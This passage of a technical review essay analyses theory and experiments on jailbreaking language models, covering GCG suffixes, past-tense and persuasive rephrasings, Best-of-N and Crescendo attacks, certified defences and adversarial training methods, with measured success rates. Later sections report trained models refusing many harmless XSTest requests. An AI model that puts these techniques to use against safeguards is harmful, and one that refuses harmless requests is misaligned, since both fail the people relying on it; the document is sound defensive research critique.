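An attacker can therefore bring out the bad part with text that is much more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than $\beta$ on average. They also assume that the bad part's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. They then prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that the number of sentences it needs is about

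$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\Big).$$

Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Its weight is about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Making bad behaviour rarer helps little, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Sampling 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log(1000)/5$, or about 1.4 sentences, to the length in the theorem.

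To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express a disagreeable personality and used it to write prompts for the original. About three sentences, close to the theory's prediction, were enough to make the original behave similarly. But the copy was only a stand-in for $\mathbb{P}_-$, which no one can extract from a real model, and disagreeable opinions are a much milder failure than instructions for building a weapon.

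The theorem's weak premise is that the bad part of the mixture stays bad and distinguishable from the good part, however long the prompt becomes. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not necessarily one with these properties. If a model gave a harmful answer at random one time in 1,000, whatever text came before, no prompt could raise that rate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker can bring out every behaviour that has a small probability.

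The result does involve some distribution shift. Wolf and colleagues describe the effective prompts as out of distribution for the well-behaved part of the model and in distribution for the badly behaved part. But the reference distribution is part of the model, so the prompts could be ordinary English or even resemble the safety-tuning data.

Su and colleagues prove two results with a different framework. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, the text around it. They assume that an attacker can change only the query and that the concept alone determines which answers are possible.

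Their first theorem explains why a pretrained model can produce harmful text without any attack. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of pretraining prompts with harmful concepts. The loss is the total variation distance between the model's answers and those in the world it imitates. If $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ training prompts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average loss on harmful prompts} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\,\right].$$

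This is a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits how much worse models do on new data than in training. The losses on both sides are averages over $\rho$, the distribution of models that training might produce, and $\pi_0$ is the distribution before training. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because harmful prompts contribute at least $\alpha$ times their own average loss to the overall average. If the bracket is 2% and 10% of the prompts are harmful, the bound is 20%, so the model must imitate harmful answers fairly well. If only 1% are harmful, the bound is 200% and guarantees nothing, so a model could imitate its corpus well on the whole but do badly on the harmful part.

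The second theorem concerns jailbreaks after safety tuning. For a concept with $n$ possible answers, Su and colleagues represent a model's output as a list of $n$ probabilities and call it harmful if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least $p$. They assume that tuning leaves the harmful answers possible, and that the attacker can move the list by a distance $\epsilon$ towards the harmful zone. For a model drawn at random from those that tuning might produce, the probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

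$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a + \epsilon\sqrt{n-1})\big).$$

The value $a$ increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely the tuned models are concentrated in the region the attacker cannot reach, relative to an even spread over all possible outputs. When $n$ is large, even a small $\epsilon$ can bring $\Phi$ close to 1.

But $\gamma_s$ can also be enormous. If tuning confined the models to a region 90% as wide as the whole space in each of 10,000 directions, their density there would be about $10^{458}$ times that of an even spread. The bound could then fall far below zero and be uninformative. Safety tuning is meant to concentrate models in safe regions, so the theorem becomes weaker as tuning works better. The assumption about $\epsilon$ also already includes much of what the theorem is meant to prove, because the main question is whether an attacker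 can move the output far enough by changing the wording.

The premise that harmful answers remain possible is more plausible. When tuning penalises a model for moving away from an earlier model, the theoretically best policy still gives some probability to any answer that had some before tuning. Su and colleagues tried to weaken this effect by comparing the tuned model's responses to harmful prompts with the responses of an earlier model that was also given a safety instruction. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, this cut the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. These modest gains are consistent with their explanation but don't test the theorem itself.

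### Certificates for narrow attacks

A defender can accept all of this and still argue for guarantees against small, clearly stated changes. Automated suffix attacks are common and easy to run, so a proof that covered them would be valuable even if it did not cover role-play attacks.

SmoothLLM, the majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, comes with a certificate of this kind. The formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. This assumption gives a lower limit on the probability $b$ that a single altered copy is safe. With $N$ copies, the probability that the defence holds is

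$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,b^t(1-b)^{N-t}.$$

If $b$ is 80%, ten copies give a probability of 99.4%.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate of real suffixes on two 7-billion-parameter models fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero. They therefore assume only that a suffix works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and estimate $\varepsilon$ from experiments. In their example for Llama 2 and GCG, changing six characters lowers the success rate to 5%.

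The new assumption is more realistic, but the certificate now depends on the attacks in the experiments. It also applies to each suffix separately, whereas the measured success rate is presumably an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any small change and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 5%, but the durable suffixes succeed in every vote, however many copies are added. An attacker who tries many suffixes and keeps the ones that work would find them, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes.

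A stronger kind of certificate covers every change up to a stated size, however the attacker finds it. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim such a certificate for token changes in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defence hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens, asks the model whether to refuse, and takes a majority vote over many selections. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG when the model sees 70% of the tokens.

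That radius can't be right. If each selection keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the selections. The proof assumes nothing about how the model votes when it sees a changed token, so those votes could all go the wrong way and outnumber the rest. More generally, suppose the prompt has $m$ tokens, the model sees $k$ of them and the attacker changes $R$. The proof requires the winning response to lead the vote by a margin of more than

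$$2\left(1 - \binom{m-R}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\right).$$

At 70%, one changed token makes the required margin 1.4, but the margin can never exceed 1. The theorem as printed requires a smaller margin, which doesn't follow from its proof.

Showing the model fewer tokens does allow a genuine certificate. For a prompt of 100 tokens, showing ten at a time could certify up to six changes if the vote were nearly unanimous. But at that setting, the model scored only 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 68% when it saw 90% of the tokens. The defence may still work well against real attacks, since the researchers report that it cut GCG's success rate from 84% to 1.2% at the 70% setting. However, this measured result doesn't cover attacks they didn't try.

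Long conversations weaken certificates further. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 95% in each turn, the guarantee after 20 turns is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by assuming that a safe conversation usually remains well inside the safe region. If the probability of this is at least 98% per turn, the guarantee after 20 turns rises to 67%.

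In the main experiments, this guarantee covers changes of up to five characters in each message. Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't cover attacks that work through meaning, such as Crescendo, which gradually leads up to a harmful request. Six models stayed safe more often than the certified rate even under Crescendo-style attacks, but this doesn't show that the guarantee applies to those attacks. The theorem also requires a limit that holds for every conversation, whereas the researchers estimated the probabilities in the bound by sampling, which can miss the worst conversation.

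The best case for narrow certificates is a simpler defence called erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is always the original request without the attacker's suffix, so the defence catches every such attack if the filter flags the original request. The proof does not depend on how suffixes work or how the attacker finds them.

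This certainty requires extra checks and leads to more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts. The versions being checked are similar, so the mistakes would overlap and the rate would probably be lower. The defence may still be worthwhile where suffixes are the main threat, but erasing suffixes does not help when an attacker puts the request in the past tense, because no suffix has been added.

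## Adversarial training on a wider range of prompts

If jailbreaks work because safety tuning left out certain kinds of prompt, tuning on more kinds should stop more of them. The past-tense experiment tested this for a single kind. In adversarial training, a program instead repeatedly alters inputs to make the current model fail, and the developer trains the model on the altered inputs. Some recent methods combine both approaches, and experiments that leave one out show which failures each one fixes.

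### Continuous adversarial training

The most direct form of adversarial training runs a jailbreak such as GCG throughout training. R2D2 does this, but it is slow because GCG has to try many token replacements. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward passes through the model for each adversarial example in R2D2's training. Their own method needs 10, and they estimate that it uses at least 299 times less computation over a whole training run.

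The saving comes from altering numbers instead of words. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Continuous adversarial training adds a small perturbation $\delta_i$ to each embedding, and the gradient shows which direction makes a harmful answer more probable. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a harmful request $x$, and $y^-$ is a harmful answer, the search looks for

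$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le r}\; \log p_\theta\big(y^- \mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

The developer then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is a refusal. This makes the harmful answer less probable and the refusal more probable on the perturbed request. The last term keeps the model answering ordinary requests.

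The search for perturbations is essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma without it, using a closely related loss, the model became no more robust. One likely reason is that, as with repeated sampling, a model that already refuses a plain request almost every time has little left to learn from it. The search can find a nearby input that the model refuses only half the time, which makes the loss large again.

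It is less obvious why this training should protect a model against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius $r$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. If two embeddings have equal length and are roughly at right angles, they are about 1.4 times that length apart. The permitted region around a token would then contain no other token, so even a perfect guarantee for that region wouldn't cover changing a single word. Any protection against rewritten prompts has to come from generalisation beyond that region.

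*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls as the radius of the perturbations used in training grows. But linear regression is a very different task from refusing harmful requests, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

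The generalisation also has gaps. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked for a story politely. It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but answered polite ones. Their own models had a similar weakness, which they blame on training data in which nearly all the harmful requests were commands. The models had learned to refuse a style of sentence, which looks like a failure to cover enough phrasings in training.

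### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fall short in two ways. Let $\ell^*$ be the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of a prompt can cause, and $\hat\ell$ the highest loss that the search finds. The developer wants $\ell^*$ to be low on average over natural language, $q$, but training measures only the average of $\hat\ell$ over a dataset $D$. We can write the difference as

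$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]}_{\text{poor coverage}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell]}_{\text{poor search}}.$$

Suppose the search finds a 5% failure rate on the dataset, where the true worst case is 12%, and the worst case over natural language is 40%. Training then misses 35 percentage points, 28 because of poor coverage and 7 because of poor search. Hu and colleagues think earlier methods improved the search but neglected coverage.

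Their distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts follows the same division. They score a prompt by its probability in natural language given that a harmful answer follows it:

$$\tilde q(x) \;\propto\; q(x)\cdot \Pr\nolimits_q(\text{harmful answer} \mid x).$$

Data-specific prompts have a high score. Model-specific ones have a low score but still work on some particular model.

The score combines how common a prompt is with how often it leads to harm. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer 0.1% of the time but is 1,000 times as common as one that always does gets the same score. A high score therefore doesn't mean a prompt is an effective attack, and no one can calculate the score without knowing $q$. In practice, Hu and colleagues treat transfer between models as a sign that a prompt is data-specific.

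### Working backwards from the answer

To widen coverage, Hu and colleagues need prompts that could plausibly precede a harmful answer. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also produce a prompt from an answer. Prompts that Hu and colleagues generated this way to attack Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models, far more often than GCG suffixes or random misspellings did.

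Their method, distributional adversarial training, applies continuous perturbations to these generated prompts. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y^-)}\Big[\max_\delta\Big(\log p_\theta\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta\big)\Big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful answers and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's responses to ordinary requests. The average over generated prompts is meant to improve coverage, and the maximum over $\delta$ supplies the search.

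In the experiments, however, these two parts overlap. Hu and colleagues set practically no limit on the size of $\delta$, only on the number of search steps, which was 20 for Llama. With unlimited perturbations and a perfect search, one could turn a prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt with the same number of tokens, and the choice of starting prompt would hardly matter. It matters in practice because the search is short, so more varied prompts may help partly by giving the search better places to start.

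### Results for Llama 3 8B

Hu and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and tested on 100 from another, JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of test requests on which each attack succeeded. "MixAT" here is a version of an earlier method that trains on paraphrases and GCG suffixes as well as continuous perturbations.

| Training | GCG suffixes | Prompts refined by another model | Random variants | Unchanged request, resent | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack |
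|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts and search | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Continuous training stopped the random variants (the Best-of-N attack) but did little against the diffusion prompts, and training on diffusion prompts without the search did the reverse. Each of these ablations left 88% of the requests open to at least one attack, while the combination lowered this to 36%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 18% with the combined method, 93% with continuous training and 75% with MixAT.

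Training on more diffusion prompts per request also helped, with the diffusion attack's success rate falling from 54% with 1 prompt to 22% with 16. The table reports a higher rate, 32%, for another model trained on 16 prompts per request. The two models may differ in how readily they refuse, since the experiment that varied the number of prompts appears to have used settings that gave somewhat lower compliance with harmless requests.

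The comparison with continuous training is not perfectly controlled either. Hu and colleagues describe the optimiser settings as matched, but their appendix lists a different learning rate and batch size for the two methods on Llama, and a different weight on ordinary requests. These mismatches seem unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 32% on diffusion prompts, but they make smaller differences in the table harder to interpret.

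### How wide was the coverage?

Almost all of the advantage over earlier methods comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same kind of generator as the new training prompts. For continuous training and MixAT on Llama, the success rate of this one attack equals the share of requests broken by at least one attack. We can work out limits for the other four attacks together, because the share that at least one of them breaks can't be lower than the highest individual rate or higher than their sum:

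| Training | At least one of the other four attacks |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 13% to 17% |
| MixAT | 4% to 10% |
| Diffusion prompts and search | 8% to 18% |

On these attacks, the new method was probably no better than MixAT and may have been worse. The test requests were new, so the model learned something general about diffusion prompts. But the past-tense experiment had already shown that examples of one kind of prompt can protect a model against new requests of that kind. To show that the training covers natural language, researchers would need to test the model on kinds of prompt that the generator didn't supply.

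Hu and colleagues open their paper with two such kinds of prompt, past-tense requests and translations, but include neither in the main table or the appendix's list of attacks. The omission matters because adversarial training has failed against past-tense requests before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that R2D2 gave harmful answers to 98% of requests in the past tense and 94% in the future tense. Hu and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test them on past-tense requests and translations without further training.

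They attribute MixAT's weakness against diffusion prompts to its reliance on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) used GCG suffixes for only 10% of the adversarial examples in this version. Another 45% were paraphrases in fluent English, drawn from 40 persuasion strategies. MixAT's 77% failure rate is better evidence that training on one family of natural prompts may not protect a model against another. Training on diffusion prompts could have the same limitation.

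Hu and colleagues also tested which generated prompts are worth training on. For each request, they had kept the 16 of 1,000 prompts that worked best on the model they were about to train. When they trained another model on the 16 that worked worst, the diffusion attack succeeded for 61% of requests, compared with 22% for the model trained on the best 16. Training on even one effective prompt per request protected the model better than training on the 16 worst.

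They conclude that training prompts must be data-specific. But both sets of prompts came from the same generator and differed in how well they worked on one particular model. The experiment shows that a developer should train on prompts that currently make the model fail, which is also the idea behind searching for the worst perturbation. One could test whether the prompts must also be natural by comparing them with GCG prompts that work equally well on the same model.

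### The bound for the diffusion model

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem to support the use of generated prompts. Suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. For each harmful answer $y$, compare the prompts that precede it in natural language with those that the diffusion model generates for it. If the total variation distance between the two is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

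$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss on natural prompts and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the average on generated ones. The proof is short. The averages of a function between $-M$ and $M$ under two distributions can differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance, and averaging this over the harmful answers gives the result.

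For a loss between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate, $M$ is 1 and the bound is $2\varepsilon$. Two averages of such a loss cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. Subtracting one half from the loss reduces $M$ to 0.5 and tightens the bound to $\varepsilon$, which is informative whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

Either way, $\varepsilon$ may be large. If half of the natural prompts for a typical answer are in languages or formats that the diffusion model never produces, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Measuring $\varepsilon$ would require the true distribution of natural language, which is unknown.

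Selecting the best prompts moves the training data further from natural language. If we keep 16 of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, the total variation distance between the selected set and the full set is $1 - 16/1000 = 0.984$, where the maximum is 1. So even if a diffusion model matched natural language perfectly, the prompts selected from its output would be almost as far from natural language as possible. Yet the selection made the trained model much more robust, which the theorem can't explain.

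The main text and the appendix also define the population risk differently. In the main text, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is an average over all of natural language, $q$, while the proof averages over $\tilde q$, the part of natural language with harmful answers. The narrower definition is sensible, since a model shouldn't refuse when the right answer is harmless, but it means the theorem doesn't limit over-refusal. The theorem also assumes that harmful answers occur in training as often as they do in natural language, whereas Hu and colleagues used one set of 100 requests.

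Finally, the training loss has no upper limit because it contains logarithms of probabilities. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer could clip the loss to satisfy the theorem. In their experiments, however, they removed the loss thresholds of the original continuous method because the model became more robust without them.

### The cost in refused requests

The combined method and continuous training both lowered Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 66.0% to 46.4%, so the combined method's better resistance to diffusion prompts did not come from a greater readiness to refuse, at least on this measure. When Hu and colleagues used gentler settings that kept compliance close to the original level, their method resisted diffusion prompts about as well as earlier methods did at full strength. That resistance was weak, since the prompts succeeded on at least 77% of requests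 under every earlier method they tested.

The true drop in compliance with harmless requests could be much larger than 20 points. Dékány and colleagues measured 98.0% compliance for the same original model on XSTest's harmless requests, 32 points higher than Hu and colleagues did. For MixAT with suffixes, the two papers report nearly the same figure, 47.6% and 45.6%. This kind of training therefore cuts the number of harmless requests that the model answers by about 30% in Hu and colleagues' measurements and by about half in Dékány and colleagues'. The papers presumably scored responses differently or used different prompt settings. XSTest's requests are chosen to sound dangerous, so over-refusal in everyday use should be lower.

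### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

A developer can also change how much each example counts without changing the prompts or the search. WARDEN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does this with KL reweighting, whereas existing methods weight all the losses equally. They tested it on 40 requests with four attacks. The table gives each model's average success rate over the attacks and the share of 40 simple, harmless queries it answered.

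| Model and existing method | Attack success, plain average | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless queries answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, continuous preference tuning | 22.62% | 12.13% | 97.5%, 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, continuous preference tuning | 44.12% | 20.63% | 97.5%, 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous training (learned weighting) | 6.25% | 0% | 100%, 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous training (calculated weighting) | 6.25% | 4.5% | 100%, 100% |
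| Llama 3 8B, MixAT (learned weighting) | 3.125% | 1.25% | 90%, 100% |

Only Mistral showed a large fall in attack success with little extra refusal. Zephyr and the Llama model that reached 0% also began refusing many harmless queries, which may account for much of their gain. The improvement over MixAT amounts to three requests, since GCG broke five of 40 before and two after.

How well reweighting works depends heavily on its strength. In the Mistral experiment, Zhang and colleagues got the 20.63% attack success rate by calculating the best strength at every training step. When they fixed the strength in advance, attack success was 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting.

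These averages also understate how often a determined attacker could succeed. After WARDEN, the most successful attack on Mistral still worked for 32.5% of requests, so an attacker who tried all four attacks would succeed at least that often.

### Different repairs for different failures

Dékány and colleagues provide independent evidence that coverage and search repair different failures. They trained Llama 3 8B on persuasive paraphrases, on continuous perturbations, and on both, and tested each model on 40 requests:

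| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | GCG suffixes | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Continuous perturbations | 30% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Both, on separate examples | 10% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Perturbations added to paraphrases | 0% | 22.5% | 25% |

Training on paraphrases almost eliminated failures on paraphrases but did nothing against suffixes. Training on continuous perturbations had nearly the opposite effect. A greater readiness to refuse can't explain this pattern, because it should have improved resistance to both attacks. With only 40 requests, each one changes the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, but the main differences are far larger than that.

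The search for adversarial prompts also has to continue as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the adversarial examples in advance, using the original model, the share of requests broken by at least one attack rose from 25% to 52.5%. A fixed set of hard examples becomes less useful as the model learns to handle them. Similarly, testing a model on old jailbreaks shows little about how it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

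These results support part of the causal claim. Diffusion prompts became much less effective after training on similar ones, so wider coverage made a difference. But missing coverage can't be the whole explanation, because continuous training used no misspelled prompts and still cut the success rate of random variants from 99% to 0%. It also stopped the attack that resends an unchanged request, which involves no new kind of prompt.

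One could defend the causal claim by counting perturbed embeddings as coverage. Continuous training would then cover inputs close to the original request, and diffusion prompts would lie too far away. This describes the results reasonably well, but it requires a measure of closeness chosen in advance. A scrambled word usually splits into different tokens, whose embeddings may be far from those of the original. Without a measure that places random variants inside the covered region and diffusion prompts outside it, we can only tell which prompts were covered by seeing which attacks fail.
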